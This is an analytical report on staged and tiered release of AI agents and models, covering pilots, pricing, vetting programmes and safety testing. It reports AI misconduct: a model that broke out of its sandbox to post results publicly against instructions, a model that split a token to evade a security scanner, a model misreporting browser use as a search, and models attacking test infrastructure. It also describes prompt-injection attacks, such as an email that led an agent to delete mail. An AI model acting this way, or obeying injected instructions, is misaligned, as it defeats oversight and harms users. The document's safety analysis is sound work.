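**What the agent may do.** Developers can add abilities while they add users. Claude in Chrome is the clearest case:

1. In September 2025, as Anthropic went from 1,000 to 10,000 users, the extension gained the ability to keep working after the user switched to another tab.
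2. In November, when all Max subscribers got access, it could run tasks on a schedule and carry out an approved plan without asking again until it had finished.
3. In December, with the opening to all paid plans, users could record a series of steps for Claude to repeat.
4. In August 2026 it began approving actions by itself if a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, let them through.

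The first 1,000 subscribers tested a more limited agent than the one Anthropic later gave to all paying subscribers. They didn't have scheduled tasks, so Anthropic could learn little about that feature from their experience.

Gemini Spark grew in a similar way. It began with Google's own services, such as Gmail and Drive, and could organise files on a Mac from June. From the end of July, at first only in the United States, it could also use Chrome, including websites where the subscriber was already logged in. Subscribers had to give permission for this, and Spark handed control back to them before a payment.

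Some abilities stay on the more expensive plan after the agent becomes available on cheaper ones. For example, only eligible Pro subscribers can reach their dot by text message. Other abilities are not available on any plan. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* reports that Duet will not trade securities or transfer money between accounts, even if the user approves.

### Why start with the most expensive plan?

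Agents cost more to run than chatbots because one short instruction can set off a long series of steps. In an example from FrenchWeb's *Derrière les Dots, OPEN AI recadre ses prix*, an agent asked to fix software may read several files, change the code, run tests and then make further corrections. The developer pays for computing power at every step, while the subscriber's monthly fee stays the same.

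Suppose an agent used $30 of computing power per subscriber each month, an invented figure because developers don't usually publish what an agent costs. Before other costs, the developer would lose $10 per subscriber on a $20 plan and have $70 left on a $100 plan. OpenAI's reported accounts suggest that it faces this kind of cost pressure. FrenchWeb reports that the company's spending on inference, which means running models for users, quadrupled in 2025. Its adjusted gross margin reportedly fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of the change came from agents.

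A high price does not guarantee a profit. In January 2025, the month OpenAI launched Operator, Sam Altman said the company was losing money on the $200 plan because subscribers used it much more than expected. People who expect to use a product heavily have the most reason to buy the top plan, and the cost of serving them offsets some of the extra revenue.

In September 2025, Altman announced that some coming features would go only to Pro subscribers at first because they needed so much computing power, and that some new products would carry an extra charge, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI yeni ChatGPT özelliklerini herkese sunmayacak*. He also said that OpenAI wanted to bring the costs down and make the features more widely available. Dots also started on Pro a year later, but the announcement isn't direct evidence of why.

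Gupta reports in *OpenAI VP hints ChatGPT ‘unlimited’ era may be coming to an end* that Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, compared an unlimited AI plan to an unlimited electricity plan in a podcast interview and expected OpenAI's pricing to change. If subscribers paid for each task, a developer would have less reason to keep an agent off the cheaper plans, because heavy users would cover their own costs.

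Computing capacity is also limited. In April 2025 Altman said that GPUs, the chips that run AI models, were "still scarce" and that OpenAI was working to add tens of thousands of them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI doubles GPT-4o and GPT-4-mini-high rate limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Three months later, OpenAI delayed Plus subscribers' access to ChatGPT agent and blamed demand, which fits this explanation well.

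Scarce capacity explains why the first group is small, but not why it consists of the people who pay most. A developer could limit numbers equally well with a lottery or a waitlist open to every plan, and Anthropic came close to this with Duet. Starting with the most expensive plan makes more sense if the developer also wants to give people a reason to upgrade.

Anthropic has advertised priority access for Max subscribers since it introduced the plan in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts $200-per-Month Subscription to Claude AI Model*. Subscribers received this access to Claude in Chrome four months later. OpenAI likewise released Operator to ChatGPT Pro subscribers weeks after introducing that plan.

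OpenAI launched dots on the same day it cut the usage limits on its $200 plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*, usage in Codex and Work fell from 20 times the Plus allowance to 10 times, and the weekly cap on GPT-6 Pro messages fell from 200 to 100. Existing subscribers kept their old limits for a while. The new agent, which Plus did not have, gave people a reason to keep paying $200 for less usage, although the $100 plan also included a dot.

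Outsiders can't easily tell how many people upgrade to get an agent, but some clearly do not. BGR's reporter, a Plus subscriber in Europe, never wanted to pay $200 a month for Operator. Early access is also worth less when a rival offers something similar for less money. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* compared the prices on the day Anthropic announced Duet, noting that Duet would come with a $20 plan while dots started at $100. OpenAI opened dots to its own $20 plan 42 days later. It did not mention Duet as a reason and may have planned the date well before, but competition probably makes a long gap between plans harder to maintain.

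Meta's position is different because most of its revenue comes from advertising. It already has billions of daily users and can offer them Muse inside WhatsApp. Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse separate from its advertising systems, so the free version does not pay for itself through advertising as Meta's products usually do. The company wants new sources of revenue, but a large audience that might later subscribe is probably worth more to it than a few months of fees from early users.

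## Whether a paid first stage makes an agent safer

Money and scarce chips explain much of the order in which subscribers get an agent, but developers also say a small first stage is safer. They can find and fix problems while few people are using the agent, then give more people access. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2019, years before it had any subscribers.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The model could write a page or more of coherent text, which was unusual at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced it in February and explained why OpenAI was withholding the full model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published a much smaller version instead. It expected that some researchers could rebuild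 the full model, but thought that withholding it would limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI released a larger version, gave the two largest to partners working on AI and security, and began calling its method "staged release."

By the time OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, its partners had some results. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

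Staging GPT-2's release may have prevented misuse, but the model may never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had staged the release of its own model, Grover. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, valued GPT-2 as a precedent for handling riskier systems later.

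OpenAI has since changed its reasoning. *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI treated GPT-2 with more caution than its apparent power called for. The company now favours "iterative deployment", in which it learns from people's use of the current system how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed the contrast, saying the caution of 2019 was consistent with iterative deployment.

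A paid preview of an agent usually includes the strongest version, so any safety benefit comes more from learning from use than from gaining time. The developer can also switch the agent off if something goes wrong, whereas OpenAI could not recall copies of GPT-2 once it had released them.

For an agent, the safety argument depends on four claims:

1. A small first group limits the harm if something goes wrong.
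2. Real use reveals failures that the developer's own tests miss.
3. The first users are similar enough to later ones for the lessons to carry over.
4. The developer fixes the failures before it lets more people in.

None of these claims requires the first users to pay.

### How far a small group limits harm

The expected number of failures is the number of users times the sessions per user times the failure rate per session. Opening an agent to 1,000 people instead of a million therefore cuts the expected number of ordinary mistakes, such as wrong bookings, by a factor of 1,000.

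In the Claude in Chrome pilot, the cap of 1,000 users provided the protection, not the price, since other Max subscribers paid the same price and had to wait. OpenAI gave a dot to every Pro subscriber in the countries it covered, so the size of its first group depended on how many people had bought the plan.

Misuse is different because one determined user can do a lot of harm, and a fraudster can pay for a $100 plan, perhaps with a stolen card. A high price makes it expensive to open hundreds of accounts, and billing records may help investigators, but these are weak deterrents to a criminal who expects to make more than $100.

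A small first group also gives its users some protection against prompt injection, because a web page containing malicious instructions will rarely get a visit from one of only 1,000 agents. Attackers may not bother to target agents until more are in use. The developer therefore learns little about what will happen once attackers take an interest.

The developer can also limit the damage from each failure. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and advised them not to use Claude on financial, legal and medical sites. It also blocked some categories of site, including financial services. Selecting testers by price may make failures more damaging, because someone who spends $100 or more a month on an assistant probably uses it for work, and a work account may contain more that is worth stealing.

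### What real use reveals

The best evidence that early use reveals hidden failures is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying, which led to failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

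In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

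OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

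This is how staging should work, but a company can watch its employees' sessions more closely than its customers', and can stop them without refunding anyone. Limiting the number of users also failed to contain the GitHub incident. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. The method was a useful training technique, but a customer's private file could have spread in the same way.

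Anthropic went beyond its staff on the grounds that internal testing cannot reproduce the variety of requests people make, websites they visit and forms that malicious content takes. That seems right for a browser agent, though OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another way to learn from real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then checks the new answers for misbehaviour before any user has tried the new model.

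*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The paper also found that the method would have caught "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 reached users. The model was using its browser tool as a calculator but presenting the action as a search. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The paper attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

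Agents are harder to simulate because the developer must also imitate the websites, files and programs they use. OpenAI simulated 120,000 agent sessions by its employees, using a second model to produce the tools' responses. Once that model had enough information about the original session, a program built to tell simulated sessions from real ones did about as well as chance.

The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and it needs records of similar use. A small first stage is therefore more valuable for a new kind of agent, which has no such records, than for a new model in an existing agent, which does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also recommends small beta tests as one source of realistic queries.

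### What 1,000 users can find

Suppose 1,000 subscribers run 20 sessions each, or 20,000 in total. If each session has the same probability *p* of a certain failure, and the sessions are independent of each other, the probability of seeing the failure at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has a 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, chance of appearing at least once in 20,000 sessions. For a failure that occurs once in a million sessions, the chance is about 2 percent. The table also includes a group of 10,000 people, the size to which Anthropic expanded its pilot after three weeks, and a later audience of 10 million. All the calculations assume 20 sessions per person.

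| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 1,000 users meet it | Chance that 10,000 users meet it | Expected failures among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 200,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | 20,000 |
| Once in 100,000 | 18% | 86% | 2,000 |
| Once in a million | 2% | 18% | 200 |

A small pilot is therefore likely to find common failures but miss rare ones. Whether this matters depends on the failure. Two hundred emptied bank accounts among 10 million users would be a scandal, while the same number of duplicate calendar entries would be a nuisance.

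These are also only the chances that a failure happens, and the developer won't learn of it unless someone notices. A user may see nothing unusual on the screen when an agent sends a private document to a stranger. If the developer hears about only one failure in ten, its chance of learning about the once-in-10,000 failure falls from 86 to 18 percent.

A pilot without any failures provides some reassurance. If it ran *n* sessions and *n* is large, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is close to 3/*n*. This limit is the rate *p* at which *n* clean sessions in a row would have only a 5 percent chance of happening, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked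 for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

After 20,000 sessions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700 sessions. At that rate, 10 million users running 20 sessions each would have 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million sessions without a failure, or 150,000 users at 20 sessions each.

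The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 300 of the 20,000 sessions involved a pharmacy's website, the limit for pharmacy tasks would be 1 percent, no matter how many other sessions were clean.

Developers can use a pilot to forecast failures as well as count them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it did not produce it when tested. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across a much larger number of queries. A developer could use this to spot a growing risk before the first failure, but the forecast assumes that later queries resemble the test queries.

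### Heavy users and novices

People on expensive plans are unrepresentative of later users. They probably run more sessions, connect more accounts and try more unusual tasks, so each of them may uncover more faults than the average user. But they may also know how agents go wrong, give precise instructions and check the results. A novice who writes "sort out my insurance" and approves every request could run into failures that experienced users rarely see.

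OpenAI's simulation work gives some evidence of how well one group's behaviour predicts failures in another. When the company repeated its forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead of its own recent records, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion analysis, OpenAI found 95 percent of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Data from a different group can therefore show which failures are common and which are rare, but it gives only a rough estimate of their rates. The conversations were mostly ordinary chats, and the errors could be larger for agents with access to people's accounts.

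*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that a wider range of uses comes to light. Such a "staged release board" could also reassure auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Paid access helps a little with that fear, since a critic can buy a subscription without asking the developer for access. But it does nothing to bring in novices or people with little money.

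### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The formulas assume that sessions are independent and that the failure rate stays the same, which is only roughly true of ordinary use. If one person files the same expense report 20 times, the developer learns less than it would from 20 people doing different things.

The assumption fails completely when there are deliberate attackers. Attackers might not try a certain trick during the pilot because so few people have the agent. After the wider launch, somebody could find a wording that works and put it in thousands of emails, and many sessions would then fail on the same day for the same reason. The 20,000 clean sessions from the pilot put no upper limit on how often an attack would succeed if nobody had tried it.

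Attackers can also learn from each failed attempt, and they do not need a high success rate. A trick that works 1% of the time, sent to 100,000 people whose agents read their email, would succeed about 1,000 times. Waiting for attacks to turn up in a pilot is a poor way to measure this risk. The developer has to stage attacks itself, and Anthropic has published several rounds of such tests for Claude in Chrome.

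### The Claude in Chrome tests

For the pilot in August 2025, Anthropic prepared 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. The new safeguards stopped this attack.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including form fields that people cannot see and instructions in a tab's title. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 percent to zero. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of tests. Zero successes in 50 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent.

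Anthropic ran all these tests in an "autonomous mode" in which Claude asked for fewer approvals than by default. The risk was probably lower for someone who kept the approvals on and read them. Willison (2025) acknowledged that Anthropic did not recommend this mode, but called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents was wise without completely reliable protection.

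That is a fair judgment of the defences, but 11.2 percent is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent encounters it, not the chance that a session includes a successful attack. If one session in 10,000 included an attack (an invented figure), a pilot of 20,000 sessions would encounter about two. Even with defences this weak, there would be roughly an 80 percent chance that neither succeeded.

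In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension against a stronger, adaptive attacker, a program that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment. Each percentage in the table is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards at the start of the pilot | Safeguards in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
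| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each row keeps the model and the attacker the same, so the comparison is good evidence that the safeguards improved during the pilot. The original safeguards had halved the attacks' success rate in the August test, but here they reduced it by only about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and by even less for Opus 4.5. They may have worked better against the August attacks than against attacks in general. Anthropic cited its improvements as a reason for opening the extension to all Max subscribers, but warned that even a 1 percent success rate was a meaningful risk.

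By August 2026, the test Anthropic first developed for the pilot had become too easy. None of its attacks succeeded against three newer models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic retired it and reported results from a new test with stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent against Opus 5. With the latest safeguards, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. If each model had faced 1,000 attacks, a score of zero would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3 percent, by the rule of three, so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

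The results of 23.6, 11.2, 1.4 and 0 percent do not form a single trend, because they do not all come from the same test. With its November 2025 safeguards, Opus 4.5 let through 1.4 percent of attacks in the November test and 16.7 percent in the August 2026 test. The main change was that the attacks got harder, but Anthropic had also switched on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and replaced the model that graded the results. The fall from 16.7 percent to zero in the new test reflects both better models and better safeguards.

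Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. Anthropic's safeguards clearly improved between August and November 2025, and its 2026 models resist the newer attacks better than Opus 4.5 does. It is unknown how any of them would do against attackers who have studied the latest defences. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that a combination of known attack techniques succeeded against another model, Opus 4.8, less than 0.08 percent of the time, but says that new kinds of attack may still get through.

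### What the pilot's users contributed

When Anthropic launched the pilot, it expected users to uncover attacks and unsafe behaviour that did not appear in controlled tests. It planned to use these examples to train its models and improve the classifiers that detect attacks. It has published little about what users found.

In November 2025, Anthropic attributed its progress to better classifiers, expert red-teaming and training on attacks in simulated web pages. It did not describe any attacks that pilot users had come across. In an August 2026 post, however, it listed "real-world monitoring" as one of three sources for its library of attacks, alongside its own automated attackers and external red-teamers. It did not say how many attacks came from each.

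The published success rates all come from attacks that Anthropic staged, and it could have run those tests without subscribers. The improvement during the pilot is therefore weak evidence that the pilot caused it. Subscribers may have contributed more than the published rates suggest, because Anthropic has good reasons not to publish details of their sessions. It also wanted to learn how people preferred to give permissions, which attack tests cannot show.

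Serious faults in other agents have got past developers' checks. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a forum summary of a press report, describes an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. The attack could make Comet start password recovery for the user's Gmail account, and Perplexity then tried to fix it. Meta's Muse, which had no paid stage, sent out a message containing random bank balances after its American launch. A small preview might have exposed the fault in Muse earlier if it occurred often enough. Somebody would have had to look for the Comet flaw, so a competent red team was probably more likely to find it than 1,000 ordinary subscribers.

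### Widening access on evidence or on a date

Early use makes later users safer only if the developer acts on what it learns before giving them access. Competition makes this harder, because a company that has promised an agent for a certain month, or whose rival has just launched one, has a reason to treat the remaining problems as tolerable.

OpenAI kept to its staged plan for GPT-2 even after others had released larger language models, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Much less money was at stake then. In 2026 OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, but it acted on internal tests, not on anything subscribers had found.

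Claude in Chrome is a mixed case. Before making it more widely available, Anthropic wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero", but it did not name a target. The November results supported opening it to all Max subscribers. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic added the remaining paid plans, citing months of real-world testing but no new attack success rate. It may have had good internal evidence or decided that the November results were sufficient. Without a target named in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic based the timing on the evidence.

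A developer could solve this by publishing its conditions for expanding access when the preview starts. For example, it could promise not to expand until attacks chosen by an outside team succeeded less often than a stated rate and the agent had run 300,000 monitored sessions without a serious failure. That many sessions would put the upper limit on the rate of serious failures at one in 100,000. The developer would also have to repeat some of the tests whenever it added an important feature.

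### Who takes the risk and who waits

Unlike hired testers, subscribers to a paid preview pay the company. They get a useful product early, but they also supply information about its faults and may suffer the consequences. Anthropic's safety guide makes users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages.

The usual defence of a paid first stage is that early users volunteer. This is fairly convincing for the Claude in Chrome pilot, because people joined a waitlist for something that Anthropic described as risky, and they could stop at any time. It is less convincing if an agent appears in a plan that people bought for other reasons. It also does not cover third parties, such as someone whose medical news is in a friend's inbox and who never agreed to let an experimental agent read it.

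Later users avoid the early faults but go without the benefits while they wait. Someone who finds it hard to use a mouse, for example, might gain more from a browser agent than a programmer on a $200 plan, but may be less able to afford the subscription.

A developer can justify releasing an agent to a small group first to limit total harm, because a risk that is acceptable for 1,000 people can produce thousands of victims among 10 million. This does not justify choosing the group by what its members pay, since an agent that is safe enough for an individual $100 subscriber is generally safe enough for a $20 subscriber too. The developer could instead draw 1,000 volunteers by lottery from all its plans, including the free one, give them the agent at no charge and cover any losses it caused. It would learn at least as much about safety, but it would have to pay for the computing power itself,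 and people would have one less reason to upgrade.

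## Access by vetting instead of by price

Developers can also vet their first users, admitting people or organisations only after checking their identity or purpose, regardless of what they pay. Vetted access has become common for models that are very good at finding security flaws, where the main worry is that customers might use them to harm other people.

A price screens only for willingness to pay, and $200 a month may be cheap for both a bank's security team and a criminal gang. Vetting can check who applicants are, why they want a dangerous capability, and whether they can handle it safely, for instance by running it in an isolated environment and protecting the account from thieves. An honest student might pass the first two checks but fail the third.

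### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used both methods for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a certain file, the attack broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

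Outside access began on 3 September. RTHK's *OpenAI takes it slow and safely in GPT-6 rollout* (2026) reported that some cybersecurity customers would get access first, followed by other paying customers, but that users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan would not get it. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model was reaching Business customers and the $100 and $200 Pro plans on 4 September. Küstür's *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor* (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening it to Plus on 5 September. Plus therefore started getting access about a day after Pro, compared with 64 days for dots, although the rollout was gradual and some subscribers waited longer.

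| Users in September 2026 | Access to Astra | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | None | Price |
| Plus | In ChatGPT Work and Codex | Price |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | Also in ordinary chat, as "GPT-6 Pro" | Price |
| Selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Shortly before subscribers | Vetting |
| Alpha testers | With its full cybersecurity capabilities | Vetting |

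Subscribers who paid more could also use the model more. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gives OpenAI's estimates of 5 to 45 messages per five hours on Plus and 100 to 900 on the $200 plan, which is 20 times as many messages for 10 times the price. No plan included the restricted cybersecurity work.

Many subscribers were annoyed that other organisations went first, and TechRadar reported that Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout". The selected organisations got the general version of Astra only a day or two before subscribers, which is too little time to fix much software. Any real head start for defenders had to come from the capabilities that OpenAI withheld from subscribers.

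### How Daybreak works

A security team may need to break into its own server to find out what an attacker could do, so its requests to a model can look just like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to reduce those refusals for people the company has approved.

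OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and it also runs separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, which can cause refusals too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access, each of which reduces one kind of refusal. Daybreak Blue removes the separate screening from general models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to special models trained to refuse less, for authorised work such as writing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw.

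OpenAI tested the difference with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied with 95.0 percent. Blue made almost no difference because Sol still refused. It may help much more with everyday defensive work, which this test did not cover. The test also did not measure how well the models did the job. In another OpenAI test, on finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI attributed this to its shorter, less detailed reports.

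Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to use a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

OpenAI widened the programme in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that on the 5th the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers and promised it to all Red customers within weeks. OpenAI also let more organisations and individual researchers test Astra early for defensive work through Blue. Defenders were therefore still testing Astra for this work nine weeks after the first subscribers got the general model.

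### GPT-5.6, Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in a limited preview from 26 June to 9 July 2026. Constellation Research's explanation is that OpenAI was waiting for the US government to sign off. If so, this was a third kind of restriction, which subscribers couldn't get past by paying or by having a good reason to want the model, because everyone depended on the same official decision.

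The preview ended on the day OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI planned to adjust them as it learned from real use. Even after the wide release, OpenAI could keep the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. Price still mattered for everyone else, since free users never got Sol and received Luna, a lighter model from the same family, about a month later, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*.

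Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners through its Project Glasswing programme. TensorFeed put the number of partners at about 12, which may leave out organisations that joined later. Anthropic then released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable for general customers and Claude Mythos for vetted ones. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. According to Shao, Google's Fairwind Program was giving vetted defenders the model without its cybersecurity guardrails by early November.

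These arrangements differ in what happens if the public safeguards fail. Someone who gets around Fable's safeguards reaches the same underlying abilities that Mythos users have, whereas getting around Astra's does not give access to GPT-6 Cyber, which is a separate model. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Using a separate model therefore withholds some abilities from the public as well as some permissions. However, Astra reached the Critical level without GPT-6 Cyber's extra training, so much still depends on its public safeguards.

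### The case for vetting

The main argument is that defenders need a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before advanced attack tools become widely available.

Defenders using GPT-6 Cyber discovered 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had received the findings and the flaws had been patched.

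A smaller case from Poland is better evidence that this protects people. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in router software made by MikroTik. MikroTik released fixes, which protect only the people who install them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI picked these examples, and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

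The second argument is that vetting makes misuse easier to trace. Investigators can link a verified account to a person who has signed a statement about what they will do, not just to a payment card. A thief could still take over the account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires the security keys.

Vetting does not stop a model from misbehaving while working for an honest user. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved no malicious customer. OpenAI later built simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Approved users work with fewer safeguards, so they need to watch their agents more closely. OpenAI advises them to keep security work away from sensitive systems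 and the open internet, and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent carries them out.

### The case against

**Vetting favours large organisations.** Governments and big companies have legal departments, known names and staff to fill in applications, and they are also the best customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to approve large buyers first.

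On the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. OpenAI says the subsidised access lasts six months and is meant for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. TestingCatalog reports that more than 30 open-source projects had joined a separate scheme, Patch the Planet, which offers volunteer maintainers ChatGPT Pro and help from professional security engineers. These measures make access more affordable, but they do not help applicants whom OpenAI turns down.

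The criteria are also opaque. OpenAI told Fortune that the alpha testers for Astra included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. Its August post on Daybreak lists the checks without explaining what would make an application fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who gets to use it.

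A developer has some reason to keep details of its vetting secret. Criminals could use detailed criteria to write a convincing application, and naming the testers might make them targets. The developer could still publish how many applicants it accepts, how long a decision takes and how to appeal, since none of this would help a criminal much.

Vetting makes outside researchers less independent, because they need a company's approval to check its safety claims when they could otherwise just buy a subscription. For example, OpenAI's published cybersecurity scores for Astra come from tests with Daybreak Blue access, so a researcher with an ordinary subscription could not reproduce them. Individual researchers can apply to Daybreak, but OpenAI decides whether to admit them. A staged release board could make that decision instead.

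The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers who have access complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails. This is a strong objection to strict limits on defenders, at least for tasks that open models can already do. It is weaker for abilities that only the restricted models have.

### An attacker who can pay and a team without approval

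A criminal who buys the $200 ChatGPT plan gets 20 times as many Astra messages as a Plus subscriber, and so has more chances to find a request that works. The protection has to come from the safeguards on the public version. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones. OpenAI also screens requests separately, looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. A single answer is also far from a complete attack. Even so, vetting keeps this attacker away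 from a dangerous capability only as long as those safeguards work.

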